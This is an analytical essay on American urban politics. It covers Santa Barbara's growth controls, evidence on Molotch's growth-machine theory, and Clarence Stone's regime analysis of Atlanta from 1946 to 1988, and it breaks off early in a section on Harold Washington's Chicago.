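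House prices changed most. In 1970 the median home in Santa Barbara was worth about 1.5 times as much as the median home in Santa Maria, the main city in the north of the county. By 1990 it was worth about 2.4 times as much. In 2006 the median house on the southern coast cost $1.1 million. About 30,000 people commuted to jobs there from farther away, and large employers were leaving because their staff could not afford to live nearby.

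The limits probably contributed to this, but it is impossible to tell how much from prices alone, because scarce housing and a more desirable city both push prices up. Lodge describes a "catch-22" in which the more the city protects what makes it attractive, the more people want to live there. Estimating the effect of the limits would require comparing towns with similar beaches, jobs and climate but different rules. Santa Maria is not a close match because it lies inland.

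Growth also shifted north to Santa Maria, which added 10,200 people between 2001 and 2005, while Santa Barbara added 400. The newcomers changed county politics. By 2006, three of the five county supervisors represented the north, where politicians were friendlier to developers. Residents near the university had voted in 2001 to form a separate city, Goleta, because they feared what northern supervisors might approve.

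The growth-control movement had more than *blocking power*. It held a council majority for over two decades, with few breaks. The county also built up an expert staff who could impose conditions on oil companies and check that the companies met them. Between 1984 and 1990 its air pollution agency grew from 17 posts to 110, partly funded by fees from the industry. Planners could therefore carry out an agenda of careful regulation.

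Building homes that ordinary workers could afford required different partners: landowners, builders, lenders and neighbours willing to accept new buildings. The city's housing authority and redevelopment agency built some affordable housing. But the Los Angeles Times reports that Westmont College needed seven years to win approval for 41 staff homes, and that a hospital that wanted to house its nurses met strong local opposition. Lodge had hoped that planning would help make the city open to people of all incomes, but the Santa Barbara Independent wrote in its review of her book that this "hasn't quite worked out".

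The state has since pressed the city to plan for more homes. California requires every city to show how it will meet its housing needs, and the City of Santa Barbara's *Housing Plan FEIR CH 3 Project Description* (2026) records that the council adopted its latest housing plan in December 2023 and that the state approved it two months later. Molotch observed that landowners take their demands to a higher level of government, and people who want more housing can do the same.

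### Does growth make jobs?

Developers usually campaign by promising jobs rather than higher land values, and Molotch regards this promise as the growth machine's main support among working people. He argues that cities compete for a share of the country's jobs without adding to the total, and compares this to moving the chairs around in a game of musical chairs. The number of factories and cars the country builds next year depends on national conditions such as interest rates, not on where it builds them. If one city wins a factory, unemployed people from elsewhere move there until its unemployment rate is back near the average.

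To test this, Molotch looked at the 25 metropolitan areas that grew fastest in the 1950s and the 25 that grew fastest in the 1960s. If growth cured unemployment, most of them should have had below-average unemployment. At the end of each decade, however, unemployment was above average in 13 of the 25 areas in the 1950s group and 11 of the 25 in the 1960s group. It was also above average in 11 of the 25 areas that grew slowest in the 1960s.

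He also compared growth between 1960 and 1966 with unemployment in 1966 across 14 Californian metropolitan areas. Growth ranged from 11 to 69 percent, but unemployment stayed between 4.3 and 6.5 percent. The correlation was −0.17, meaning that faster-growing areas tended slightly towards lower unemployment, and growth accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in unemployment. With only 14 areas, though, the data are compatible by the usual 95 percent standard with a correlation anywhere from about −0.64 to +0.39, a range that includes a substantial benefit from growth.

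Three Texan areas in Molotch's tables, Midland, Odessa and Amarillo, show both the appeal and the weakness of the argument. All three were among the fastest-growing in the 1950s and the slowest-growing in the 1960s. Midland's growth fell from 163 percent to 3 percent, yet its unemployment rate also fell, from 4.9 to 3.5 percent, as did the national rate. In Amarillo unemployment hardly changed. Molotch would expect this if workers move to wherever the jobs are. But each area lost the equivalent of 17 to 20 percent of its population through migration in the 1960s. Some of those people may have left because they could not find work, and an area's unemployment rate excludes anyone who has left.

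Comparisons like these also do not show what would have happened to the same city with less growth. Migrants may move to places where jobs are already plentiful, in which case low unemployment causes growth, and it is hard to isolate the effect of growth on unemployment. And an average unemployment rate does not show whether long-standing residents got better jobs or higher wages. Molotch acknowledged that particular industries or rates of growth might be exceptions, and claimed only to have shifted the burden of proof.

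Later economists had better data. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Katz, in *Regional Evolutions* (1992), found that when an American state lost jobs, its unemployment rate returned to normal within about five to seven years, mainly because workers left. That supports Molotch, but David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that employment stayed depressed for more than a decade in places that lost factory work to Chinese imports after 2000. When workers are slow to move, winning or losing an employer matters much more to a place.

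*Identifying Agglomeration Spillovers* (2010), by Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti, estimates the local gains from a large new plant by comparing counties that won one with the runners-up that the company had nearly chosen. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Five years after the opening, existing factories in the winning counties were about 12 percent more productive than those in the losing counties, and wages had risen too. This counts against Molotch's claim that local workers get little from growth. However, the method cannot show whether the country as a whole gained, because the plant would have opened somewhere anyway.

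Even if a plant is worth having, a city may not need to pay for it. Timothy Bartik reviewed the research on business incentives in 2018 and estimated that they change the decisions of between 2 and 25 percent of the firms that receive them. The rest would have done the same without the money. Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, in *Evaluating State and Local Business Incentives* (2020), found some direct gains in employment where a subsidised firm arrived but no strong evidence of wider local growth. Domhoff also cites research finding that local taxes and environmental rules matter little when companies choose a site. Together, these studies suggest that Molotch underestimated what a good employer can do for its neighbours but was right to distrust what cities pay to attract one.

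### Does growth serve the whole city?

Peterson explained the agreement about growth differently in *City Limits*. Unlike a national government, a city cannot control the movement of people and businesses across its borders. If it taxes its richer residents heavily to help its poorer ones, some of the richer residents will move to a suburb, and the city will have less money for everyone. He therefore compared a city's interest in a strong economy to a company's interest in making a profit.

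He sorts policies by their effect on that economy. Developmental policies, such as a new port, bring in more than they cost. Redistributive policies, such as welfare payments, help people in need but weaken the city's position, so he would leave them mostly to the national government. Allocational policies, such as policing and rubbish collection, are roughly neutral. On this view, leaders unite behind growth because it is good for the city, and landowners do not need to persuade or pressure them.

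Peterson and Molotch both expect a consensus in favour of growth, so finding one does not show which of them is right. We have to ask who gains from growth. Molotch would reply to Peterson that a city has no single interest, because the same tower can enrich a landowner and cost a tenant her home. Domhoff similarly criticises theories that treat a city as a competitor in a market. New Haven seems to support them, since families there lost their homes to a programme that Dahl had described as a shared benefit.

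The plant-opening research gives Peterson some support, because it suggests that a successful project can benefit workers and firms that had no part in bringing it about. Santa Barbara is a difficult case for both Peterson and Molotch. If growth is in every city's interest, Santa Barbara should have suffered for restricting it, but its property became extremely valuable. A defender of Peterson could reply that the city strengthened its economic position by staying exclusive. That may be true, but if a city's interest can mean either building or refusing to build, we can no longer use the idea to predict which it will do. Molotch has to explain why landowners did not prevent limits that they had good reason to oppose.

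### Homeowners against developers

One answer is that most landowners are homeowners. In *The Homevoter Hypothesis* (2001), the economist William Fischel pointed out that a house is usually a family's largest asset and that its owners cannot insure it against a fall in local prices. They therefore watch local government closely and vote against anything that might lower their homes' value. Fischel expects them to dominate mainly in smaller places, where each vote counts for more. Bill Watkins, an economist in Santa Barbara, told the Los Angeles Times that "everybody who has a home has a financial incentive to oppose growth here."

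If that is right, the conflict in such places is less between exchange value and use value than between two groups of property owners. But the timing does not quite fit. Molotch and Freudenburg report that housing on the southern coast cost about the same as in the country as a whole until 1974, and by then voters had already elected the reform council and fixed the height limits. The first campaigners were not protecting million-dollar houses. Homeowners acquired that incentive later, perhaps partly because of what the campaigners had achieved, and it may help explain why the limits have lasted.

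In his chapter for Jonas and Wilson's *The Urban Growth Machine* (1999), Molotch still maintained that "virtually every city (and state) government is a growth machine". The growth that Santa Barbara refused went to Santa Maria, and a builder who loses in one town can try the next. In *Tensions in the Growth Machine*, Molotch and Logan described how businesses respond to local resistance by giving more to election campaigns, sending their branch managers into local politics and developing property themselves. Domhoff expects neighbourhoods to organise against growth, and says they succeeded in places such as San Francisco, which limited growth in 1986, and the university towns of Santa Cruz and Berkeley. But he thinks growth coalitions remained the leading force in most large cities.

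These replies defend the theory but make it harder to test, because nearly any result is consistent with a growth machine that can win, lose or move to a neighboring area. The theory is more informative when it predicts where opposition will succeed. Molotch made such a prediction in 1976 for places with an educated middle class, a tradition of volunteering and no entrenched political machine. Santa Barbara and most of the towns on Domhoff's list fit that description.

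### Do coalitions and controls change what gets built?

John Logan, Rachel Bridges Whaley and Kyle Crowder reviewed twenty years of research on growth machines in 1997. They found plenty of evidence that coalitions in favour of growth existed and had influence, but very little that cities grew faster because of them. The evidence that growth controls slowed growth was also weak. This is a serious gap, since Molotch had claimed that growth machines largely determine the conditions of life in a community.

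The effect of growth machines is hard to measure partly because, if virtually every city is one, there are hardly any other cities for comparison. The effect of growth controls is also hard to measure, because residents tend to demand them where building is already rapid. A town with controls may therefore grow faster than a town without them, even if the controls work.

Molotch reached a similar conclusion about growth controls from his own research. *Building Rules*, which he wrote with Kee Warner, compared Santa Barbara, Santa Monica and Riverside. He told UCSB, his university, that he doubted the controls had stopped growth, but they had changed the kind of growth each place got. Santa Monica's strict rules let its planners bargain with developers who wanted permission to build. The builder of one office block paid $35,000 for water-saving plumbing in an elementary school, and a shopping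 centre paid $300,000 towards services for homeless people.

A city can only bargain like this if developers badly want to build there, as they did in Santa Monica but not in New Haven. The terms of a control also matter. Molotch and Freudenburg identify Goleta's refusal of new water connections, which began in 1973, as probably one of the few controls in California that curtailed growth. A developer may win an exception to a height limit, but a ban on water connections is harder to get around because few people will buy a house without water.

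## Atlanta, 1946 to 1988: a coalition that outlasted its mayors

Atlanta's five mayors between 1946 and 1988 owed their elections to different voters. William Hartsfield and Ivan Allen Jr. relied on Black voters and well-off white voters. Sam Massell won in 1969 against the candidate most business leaders preferred. Maynard Jackson became the city's first Black mayor in January 1974, and Andrew Young, a former aide to Martin Luther King Jr., followed him in 1982. Stone wrote *Regime Politics* to explain why all five nonetheless ended up governing with the white executives who ran downtown's banks, stores and utilities, and with the leaders of the Black middle class.

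### The puzzle and the evidence

In a 2020 interview, *De quoi les villes sont-elles « capables » ?*, Clarence Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette that he had been puzzled by how much Atlanta did with a city government that had little formal power. Its leaders turned a railway town into a city built for cars, and they ended legal segregation without the violence seen elsewhere in the South. Both policies aroused fierce opposition. The people who carried them out had little in common ideologically, which makes their four decades of cooperation even more surprising.

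Stone worked from archives and from interviews with political and business leaders of different periods. He had already published a book in 1976 on the city's urban renewal between 1950 and 1970. He took the idea of "structuring" from the historical sociologist Philip Abrams and used it to trace how people built an arrangement and then altered it when circumstances changed. People who interviewed Stone remark that he writes little about the limits of his methods, although Pierre mentions an appendix in which Stone defends the historical approach. These limits matter because people who have negotiated a settlement tend to recall the negotiation as important.

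### What makes up a regime

Stone defines a regime in the book as "the informal arrangements that surround and complement the formal workings of governmental authority". A longer version adds that the purpose of these arrangements is to let public bodies and private interests make and carry out governing decisions together. Nevers (1995), in *Coopération et construction d'une capacité de gouvernement*, explains that Stone uses "governing decisions" to mean the large decisions through which a city manages conflict and responds to social change, not routine administration. "Private interests" covers churches, unions and civic groups as well as companies, though he thinks companies matter most.

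To describe a regime, a researcher has to establish who takes part and what they bring, how they cooperate when nobody can give orders to everybody, and what they are trying to do that none of them could do alone. In Atlanta the executives brought money, credit and expertise, while the Black leaders brought votes and the trust of their community. They bargained in private, and their purpose was to rebuild the centre while keeping racial peace. Stone thinks that which banker the mayor will telephone first, which isn't in the city charter, is often more important than the mayor's formal powers, which are.

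Pierre objects that if "governing coalition" just means the people with a say in governing, then every city has one by definition. The term is only useful if we can tell members from outsiders without looking at who won. One way would be to record whom officials consult before announcing a plan and who first reads about it in the newspaper.

### Votes, land and lunch counters

Until 1946 Georgia's Democrats barred Black voters from their primary, which usually decided the election. After the federal courts ended the ban, a registration drive added nearly 20,000 Black voters to the rolls and raised the Black share of Atlanta's electorate to more than a quarter (Stone 1986, *Atlanta*). Mayor Hartsfield saw that he could take Black leaders on as junior partners in a coalition for economic growth and racial moderation. In 1948 the city hired its first eight Black policemen, which Black leaders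 had long wanted, although the officers could not arrest white people.

Both partners opposed the rural politicians, such as Eugene Talmadge, who dominated Georgia through an electoral system that gave small counties far more weight than their populations justified. According to *Now and Then* (Stone, 2015), the Black leaders chose the businessmen because, unlike Talmadge, the businessmen would negotiate. Robert Woodruff, the head of Atlanta-based Coca-Cola, worried about how the city looked to the rest of the world.

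The first large bargain concerned land. In 1952 Atlanta annexed enough of its suburbs to triple its area and add about 100,000 people, most of them white. Hartsfield and the businessmen thereby secured a tax base and postponed a Black majority. Black leaders accepted the annexation, even though it diluted the vote they had just won, because Black residents badly needed room for housing. White resistance had confined their growing population to a few crowded districts, and the larger city had open land on its western side. Black and white representatives negotiated, district by district, where Black families could build and buy.

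These agreements held only when the partners could enforce them. Drawing on Stone's 1976 book, Domhoff describes in *Atlanta* how the businessmen agreed to sites for low-income housing in exchange for Black support for urban renewal, and how a middle-income white neighbourhood then blocked the sites. In December 1962 Mayor Allen even had barricades put across a road to stop Black buyers from moving into a white area, but a court made him take them down.

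In 1960 Black students began sit-ins at segregated lunch counters, including the one at Rich's, the largest department store. They had no patience with quiet bargaining, and their protests divided the Black community by generation. Allen, then president of the Chamber of Commerce, negotiated a settlement with the older Black leaders in March 1961. The stores would serve everyone, but only after the schools began to desegregate later that year. Many students thought their elders had betrayed them. The schools admitted nine Black pupils peacefully in August, and the lunch counters followed. Two years later Allen, by then mayor, went to Washington to speak in favor of a federal law against segregation in hotels and restaurants.

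The coalition deserves only part of the credit for this. Students forced the issue, and federal judges had ordered the schools to desegregate. The partners supplied a way to settle, through people on each side who knew one another and could commit others to a timetable. Stone, quoted by Nevers, calls this "a vast reservoir of skill" in biracial negotiation.

### The transit votes of 1968 and 1971

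Downtown business leaders, led by Rich's, wanted a rapid transit system to bring shoppers and office workers into the centre. In 1968 they asked voters to fund it with property taxes. Black leaders opposed the plan, complaining that nobody had consulted them about the routes or the jobs, and voters rejected it.

The second plan relied on a one per cent sales tax. Such a tax falls hardest on the poor, who spend most of what they earn, so Black leaders asked for something in return. Massell and the transit authority promised to cut the bus fare from 40 cents to 15 and hold it there for seven years. They also promised jobs for Black workers and a branch line towards Perry Homes, a public housing project on the west side. In November 1971 the plan passed in two of the four counties that voted. In Fulton County, which contains most of Atlanta, the margin was under 500 votes.

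These two votes are the closest the book comes to an experiment. The city and its business leaders were much the same in 1968 and 1971, but the terms offered to Black voters had improved a great deal. The margin was so thin that these concessions could easily have decided the result. The comparison is not clean, though, because the tax had also changed, and homeowners who disliked a property tax may have minded a sales tax less. Passengers immediately got the cheap fare they had been promised, but the authority never built the promised line to Perry Homes.

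### Maynard Jackson and the businessmen

The executives anticipated Jackson's election. In an interview recorded by the historian Ronald Bayor (Bayor and Sweat, 1988), Dan Sweat describes how they recruited him to run Central Atlanta Progress, the downtown business organisation. Sweat had been chief administrator at city hall and had worked in the anti-poverty programme, and Black leaders trusted him. The businessmen told him that they could no longer meet at a private club on a Saturday afternoon and settle things with the mayor. Black voters were about to elect a Black mayor, and neighbourhood groups, environmentalists and women's organisations all wanted a say.

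Atlanta Studies' *The Atlanta Way* (2021) recounts that Jackson at first tried to govern with the support of Black residents of all classes and liberal white residents. When Sweat and his chairman paid their courtesy call, Jackson told them that Central Atlanta Progress was the most important organisation in the city and that he could not work with it. He wanted the heads of the local NAACP and the National Organization for Women on its board. Sweat refused because members had to be chief executives. For some time afterwards, whenever the businessmen wanted a discussion, Jackson insisted on including other people. Sweat replied that the businessmen would not sit down "on equal terms" with the self-appointed head of some neighbourhood association.

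In 1974 Sweat's organisation surveyed its members' worries and wrote them up in a letter to Mayor Jackson, including a line that they perceived him as anti-white. Sweat offered to take the line out, but Jackson told him to leave it in. A reporter had the story within minutes of the meeting, and it made a front-page headline that Sweat still regretted fourteen years later.

The most important fight was over contracts. Sweat recalled Jackson calculating that Black firms received about a tenth of one per cent of the city's budget. Sweat had spent years in city hall and could not remember anyone, including Jackson, raising the matter before: "It just wasn't something that we thought about." This illustrates Stone's claim that partners learn about one another's needs and overlook everyone else's. Black leaders had been in the coalition for a quarter of a century, but as junior partners who bargained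 over housing and policemen rather than building contracts.

Jackson had leverage because the business community badly wanted a new airport terminal. He held up the work until white contractors agreed to form joint ventures with minority-owned firms, so that each large contract would have a Black partner. He also threatened to withdraw the city's deposits from banks that had no Black executives or directors. Many businessmen assumed the joint ventures would mean paying off the mayor's friends for doing nothing. AUC Woodruff Library's *The Atlanta Airport* records that the terminal nevertheless opened on schedule and on budget, and that other cities copied the joint-venture arrangement.

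By then the two sides were working together again. They talked privately at the Commerce Club and in the Action Forum, which Atlanta magazine's *The business blueprint for the Atlanta we know today* describes as a place for Black and white leaders to settle their differences. In 1977 Jackson dismissed about 900 striking sanitation workers, most of them Black and poorly paid, and the businessmen and several leading Black ministers backed him. Sweat came to think the joint ventures were the best thing Jackson did. By 1988 Jackson was out of office and sat on the board he had once refused to deal with.

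Jackson had won on contracts and bank boards, where the businessmen accepted terms they had fought. But they gave up very little on the makeup of the governing coalition, adding some Black business people but not the neighbourhood associations.

### The neighbourhoods lose their place

Those associations had looked like a serious alternative. In the early 1970s residents of several old districts near the centre, many of them white and middle-class, stopped a motorway planned through their streets. They formed a Citywide League of Neighborhoods and helped elect Jackson. His administration set up Neighborhood Planning Units, which let residents review zoning and planning decisions. But by the early 1980s the movement had little influence on the city's direction, and Young supported a new parkway through some of the same districts.

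Stone's explanation begins with a problem that the economist Mancur Olson made famous. Everyone on a street benefits if the motorway goes elsewhere, whether or not they went to the meetings, so each resident has a reason to leave the meetings to others. A group can overcome this with *selective incentives*, rewards that go only to those who help, but the League had almost none. Volunteers will turn out when bulldozers are on the way, but it is much harder to keep them attending meetings about sewers and housing policy for five years. Stone quotes a party worker on this point: "Enthusiasm for causes is short-lived, but necessity of making a living is permanent." Race added to the difficulty, since homeowners restoring Victorian houses and tenants in public housing wanted different things from the city.

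The planning units outlasted the movement. Brown, in *A Comparative Analysis of Participatory Governance*, found them still operating more than 35 years after Jackson created them. They can advise, and an organised neighbourhood can delay a road for years, as opponents of Young's parkway did in the courts. But advice and delay did not give residents the means to carry out their own housing programme.

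### Why the partners stayed together

The businessmen were unusually well organised. Downtown owners formed an association in 1941. In 1967 it merged with a neighbouring one to become Central Atlanta Progress, which SNAC's *Central Atlanta Progress, Inc* describes as a body of corporate chief executives and commercial property owners with a paid staff. Stone adds that Atlanta's companies expected rising executives and newcomers to take their turn at civic duties. Quarrels between different kinds of business that would have surfaced in the larger Chamber of Commerce stayed quiet. The members also shared a rule that nobody should ask companies for anything that threatened their profits.

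These executives sat on the boards of charities, colleges and arts organisations as well as banks. Suppose the head of a Black college wanted to start a clinic and needed a grant, respected backers, favourable coverage and perhaps a loan. She could seek each separately, or persuade two or three downtown executives who could arrange them all. If they helped her, she would hesitate to oppose a convention centre they wanted. Stone told Desage and Mercure-Jolette that this gave business a kind of gravitational force, and that the city's working rule became "go along to get along".

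The *small opportunities* in New Haven were mostly by-products of construction. In Atlanta they included municipal jobs for Black residents, shares in public contracts, seats on bank boards and help with projects like the clinic. These were small compared with the expressways and the stadium, but they could greatly improve a recipient's life. Herman Russell, a Black contractor, worked on the airport through a joint venture with a white-owned firm from North Carolina. His company had sales of $300.8 million in 2002, and he told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2003) that the company would not have become what it was without Jackson.

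As in New Haven, politicians were worse off outside the coalition. A Black politician who broke with the businessmen would have had to explain to his supporters why the contracts and donations were going elsewhere. In a passage that Pierre quotes, Stone denies that the white elite "created a black leadership in its own image", but he thinks the network pulled Black leaders strongly in that direction. Young seemed to go along willingly, and described his job as seeing that "whites get some of the power and blacks get some of the money".

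Self-interest explains only part of the partners' cooperation. After years of bargaining they had come to respect one another, and they were proud that Atlanta had avoided the violence of other Southern cities. Stone believes that keeping the coalition going became an aim in its own right and affected how people behaved. He may be right, though it is hard to find an episode in which the partners made real sacrifices to protect the relationship.

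### Preemptive power

Stone's 1988 article *Preemptive Power* returned to Hunter's study of Atlanta. Pluralists had taken Hunter to mean that a business elite gave orders and the rest of the city obeyed, and they easily showed that no such elite existed. Stone thought Hunter's evidence supported a different claim, that the businessmen had what he called *preemptive power*. They could not command the mayor, the voters or the Black leadership, but they could secure a position before a rival group did, and anyone with a large project then had to deal with them.

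Preemptive power differs from the systemic power that Stone described in 1980. A bank has systemic power because it holds money that the city needs, even if its president never thinks about politics. To gain preemptive power, the president has to join with other executives, find allies who can deliver votes, and keep up those relationships between projects. Wealth makes this far easier but is not enough by itself. If the managers of a city's rich companies never organised, somebody else could gain preemptive power there.

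Once a group holds the position, ordinary opposition does not dislodge it. Opponents can defeat a motorway or a tax, as they did in Atlanta, but the coalition will return the next year with another proposal. To replace it, they would have to show that they can get things done too, and find enough jobs, money and expertise to attract their own partners while the existing coalition was already offering those things.

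Jackson's first term is Atlanta's best test of the idea of preemptive power. He had the mayor's office, a large electoral following and an organised ally in the neighbourhoods, about as much as an outsider could hope for, and he still went back to the businessmen. The idea fits this well, but so does the simpler explanation that Jackson took office during a national recession, when any mayor would have worried about investment. He might have courted business even if it had been badly organised. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a city where business was rich but disorganised.

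### Who gained

Downtown property owners did very well. Forum Magazine's *Atlanta* (1969), which Central Atlanta Progress reprinted for its directors, put the building boom of the 1960s at $1.5 billion. The Black middle class also gained, first in housing and later in public jobs, contracts and political office. Black residents made up 38 per cent of the city's population in 1960 and 65 per cent in 1980, and by 1986 they held two-thirds of the seats on the city council.

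Poorer Black residents suffered much of the harm from redevelopment. Between 1956 and 1966, expressways, urban renewal and downtown building displaced one in seven of the city's people. After disturbances in two Black neighbourhoods in 1966, Allen announced a goal of 17,000 homes for people on low and moderate incomes, with 9,800 due within two years. The city completed only a few thousand. Officials blamed neighbourhoods that refused to have the homes nearby. In his 1976 study, Stone gave more weight to the business leaders, who wanted such housing built outside the city. If he is right, the residents lost out because the coalition never put as much effort into housing as it put into the stadium, not because they were defeated in a vote.

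In the chapter "Equity and Effectiveness", Stone argues that Atlanta neglected its poor because of the makeup of its governing coalition. He rejects the trade-off leaders often present between equity and effectiveness, in which a city must grow first and help its poor with the proceeds. The problems a city's leaders take seriously depend on who governs with them. In Atlanta the business elite spoke for nearly all of private civic life, so the leaders looked for solutions that suited business. A few people made decisions in private and could reward those who kept quiet, so criticism seldom reached them in time to help. They went on believing that growth would trickle down, but Stone finds that it did not.

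He compares spending on the poor to repairing a house. The spending looks like charity if one counts only this year's bill, but delay worsens the damage and raises the eventual bill. The argument is sensible, but the evidence from Atlanta that delay raises the eventual bill is mixed. The region boomed throughout the period, as the trickle-down argument would predict, while the city itself lost about 70,000 residents in the 1970s. Nevers adds that Stone never clearly answers whether the poor would have done better under the market alone, or under planning by a stronger city government.

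Stone's remedy is less convincing than his diagnosis. As Pierre describes it, Stone hopes for "social learning", in which powerful people come to see why they should accommodate those with fewer resources. But by Stone's own account, Atlanta's executives began to consider Black voters' wishes when they needed Black votes for a transit system, and those of Black contractors when Jackson delayed their airport. On this evidence, the coalition would accommodate the poor only if they had something it could not do without.

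### Was Hunter right all along?

Domhoff thinks Stone's evidence amounts to a "complete vindication" of Hunter. When Hunter asked 26 top leaders around 1950 to name the two main issues facing Atlanta, 23 chose the downtown association's plan for growth. He returned in 1970 and found the city's leaders preoccupied with rapid transit, a new airport and a downtown sports and convention centre. Black leaders named schools and housing as the issues in 1950, and housing and jobs in 1970. M. Kent Jennings, a pluralist who restudied the city between Hunter's two visits, also identified 23 of Hunter's top 27 leaders, and found that most people with a reputation for influence had used it.

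Domhoff's *The Shortcomings of Rival Urban Theories* treats Atlanta as an ordinary growth coalition, in which landowners wanted to raise the value of central land and got the compliant city government they needed. Domhoff praises Stone's research but thinks Stone's theory should start with owners looking for profit, not with officials looking for partners. He particularly dislikes the claim that preferences are fluid. If it were true, he writes, rents and profits would be optional for developers, and residents would not be much attached to their homes. He also points out that Stone takes weak city government as given, although business groups across the country had campaigned to weaken it.

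Stone agrees with Domhoff on the central point, that business dominated. Hunter's two sets of interviews support Domhoff on preferences about land, which hardly changed in twenty years. On race, however, the executives who lived comfortably with segregation in 1946 were helping to dismantle it by 1961, and by 1988 the head of their organisation was praising minority contracting. Domhoff could answer that they changed their minds to protect their investments, and Woodruff's concern for the city's image suggests that this was part of the reason.

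Even so, the owners' interest in land values does not explain what they had to concede for cooperation, or to whom. Nearly every Southern city had downtown landlords who wanted growth, and most of those cities resisted desegregation for longer than Atlanta did. Growth-machine theory predicts that Atlanta's businessmen would want a transit system, but it does not explain why they lost in 1968 and won in 1971, or why the Black middle class got contracts while the tenants of Perry Homes did not get their railway line. Stone can explain these outcomes because he asks what each partner had that the others needed. In 1971 the businessmen needed Black votes on one day in November, and after that the tenants had nothing left to bargain with.

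His account describes people outside the bargain less well. Domhoff's plainer language of domination seems right for a family whose house stood in the path of an expressway.

### What one city can prove

Atlanta's history alone shows that a new electoral majority does not always bring a new governing coalition, and that white executives and Black civil rights leaders in the Deep South could cooperate for decades while agreeing on little. It also shows that city politics does not simply reflect the economy, since the coalition's terms changed when Black residents gained the vote and again when they won the mayor's office.

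We cannot infer from Atlanta alone how common such coalitions are. Pierre calls the case deviant in most respects: Atlanta had an even racial balance, it was the financial centre of its region, and the federal government treated it as a showcase for desegregation. We also cannot tell which of its advantages mattered most, because it had rich companies, well-organised executives, an established Black middle class and a booming region all at the same time, and any of these might have kept the partners together. Stone chose the city because its politics were so stable, which makes it easier to see how a coalition lasts, but he has no failed coalition to compare it with.

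Stone treats the whole period as one stable regime because the central members and their way of cooperating stayed the same, although he says that the influence of the Black partners "expanded enormously". Someone who defined a regime by the balance of power within it could reasonably count two, with the break at 1973.

Hochschild contrasts scholars who study one city thoroughly with those who test a few simple propositions across many, and she admires Stone for drawing testable claims out of the first kind of work. Two of his claims can only be tested in other cities. If organisation matters as much as wealth, a mayor who faces rich but divided businesses should be freer to choose his partners than Jackson was. If Jackson's neighbourhood allies failed for lack of resources, a mayor backed by a stronger popular movement should get further with a programme for the poor.

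## Chicago under Harold Washington: what ambitious agendas require

Harold Washington, the first Black mayor of Chicago, had a stronger popular movement behind him than Maynard Jackson had in Atlanta. He took office in April 1983 with a programme to direct jobs and public money to the neighbourhoods, and he died of a heart attack in November 1987. In his 1993 article, Stone names Washington's Chicago as one of the few cities that moved towards expanding opportunities for the poor. The article's typology of regimes explains why a mayor who wants to do this needs much more than an election victory.

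### Four agendas and what each needs

Stone expects what a city does to depend on who belongs to its governing coalition, how the members relate to one another, and what resources they bring. The table lists his four types of American regime, ordered from the easiest task to the hardest.

| Type of regime | Governing task | Partners | Resources needed | Public involvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
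| Maintenance | Deliver routine services and keep taxes low | Hardly anyone outside government | Ordinary revenue and staff | Approval at elections |
| Development | Change the use of land to promote growth or counter decline | Officials, investors, developers and other heads of institutions | Legal power to take land, private investment, expertise, contacts within business, public subsidy | None, as long as voters do not remove the officials |
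| Middle-class progressive | Regulate development for aims such as affordable housing and environmental protection | The same leaders, less willingly, plus citizens' groups | Everything development needs, plus organisations that can inform and mobilise citizens | Steady attention, seats on boards and sometimes referendums |
| Lower-class opportunity expansion | Widen access to education, jobs and ownership on a large scale | Employers, schools, community organisations and higher levels of government | Everything a progressive regime needs, plus mass participation and probably outside money | Mass mobilisation, with people using the new opportunities |

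A maintenance regime requires little of anyone and provides little in return. Its members have to be content with things as they are, even in a declining city, and its officials give up the chance to win recognition. A development regime provides more, and Stone's example is Lee's coalition in New Haven.

Progressive governments, such as San Francisco's and Santa Monica's, want developers to build on the city's terms. Officials have to judge how much they can demand before a developer walks away, and voters have to support them for years. Organisations other than businesses can also invest. In New York, labour unions put money into the city's housing programmes, though Stone warns that inexperienced investors can be harder to work with.

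His viability rule is that a coalition must be able to "mobilize resources commensurate with its main policy agenda". His diagram of the rule orders the four agendas by difficulty, and each requires more resources than the one before. A coalition without enough resources must find more or attempt less to keep its members.

The diagram has no units, and it is hard to see what they could be, because a coalition's resources do different things. A coalition cannot replace a thousand volunteers with a bank loan, for example, or use them to condemn a building. It is therefore more useful to ask which resource a coalition lacks than whether it has enough in total.

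### Why the fourth type is "largely hypothetical"

Stone writes of expanding opportunity rather than "redistribution" because he does not think the better-off must lose whatever the poor gain. Employers, for example, also benefit from a better-trained workforce. Some policies can therefore both help poor residents and strengthen the local economy, a possibility that Peterson's categories tend to obscure. Even so, Stone calls regimes devoted to expanding opportunity "largely hypothetical" in the United States.

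Part of the difficulty is that a city has to press employers to hire differently without driving them away. Such pressure lasts only if an organised public keeps watch, and poor residents start with fewer of the skills and organisations that middle-class residents use to do so.

Expectations are a greater difficulty. Suppose a bank promises fifty jobs a year to graduates of a high school in a poor district. The pupils have watched older brothers and sisters finish school and find nothing, so only fifteen apply. The bank decides the scheme is not worth the trouble and ends it, which confirms the pupils' low expectations. Even if all fifty jobs had been filled, most pupils might not have known anyone who got one. Stone concludes that opportunities must be numerous enough and come fast enough to change what a whole class of people expects.

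A campaign on that scale would take many years and offer a mayor few results before the next election. It would also probably cost more than a city can raise by itself. Stone finds only hints of such a regime, for example in Baltimore, where a community organisation called BUILD had won a place in the governing coalition.

### A mayor without a council

Chicago's Democratic machine dominated the city under Mayor Richard J. Daley from 1955 until his death in 1976, and it held on to power under his successors. Aldermen, as Chicago calls its council members, handed out jobs and favours in their wards. The mayor handled large projects, and his planners followed the ideas of an association of downtown business leaders. Meanwhile, factories were closing, and the number of manufacturing jobs in the city fell from 668,000 in 1947 to 277,000 in 1982.

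Washington was a member of Congress when he entered the Democratic primary of 1983. He won with about 36 percent of the vote because the sitting mayor, Jane Byrne, and Daley's son, Richard M. Daley, split most of the white vote. In the general election he took just under 52 percent, on a turnout of 82 percent. Nearly all Black voters supported him, as did most Latino voters and a minority of white voters, many of them liberals who lived near the lake.

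This electoral coalition did not control the council. Twenty-nine of the 50 aldermen, 28 of them white, formed a bloc led by Edward Vrdolyak and Edward Burke, and at the first session they took over every committee. For three years they passed the mayor's budgets but rejected his appointments and most of his other proposals. Washington could block their measures with his veto because they lacked the votes to override it. As a result, neither side could do much that required a new law. Chicagoans called the standoff the Council Wars, after a comedian's sketch.

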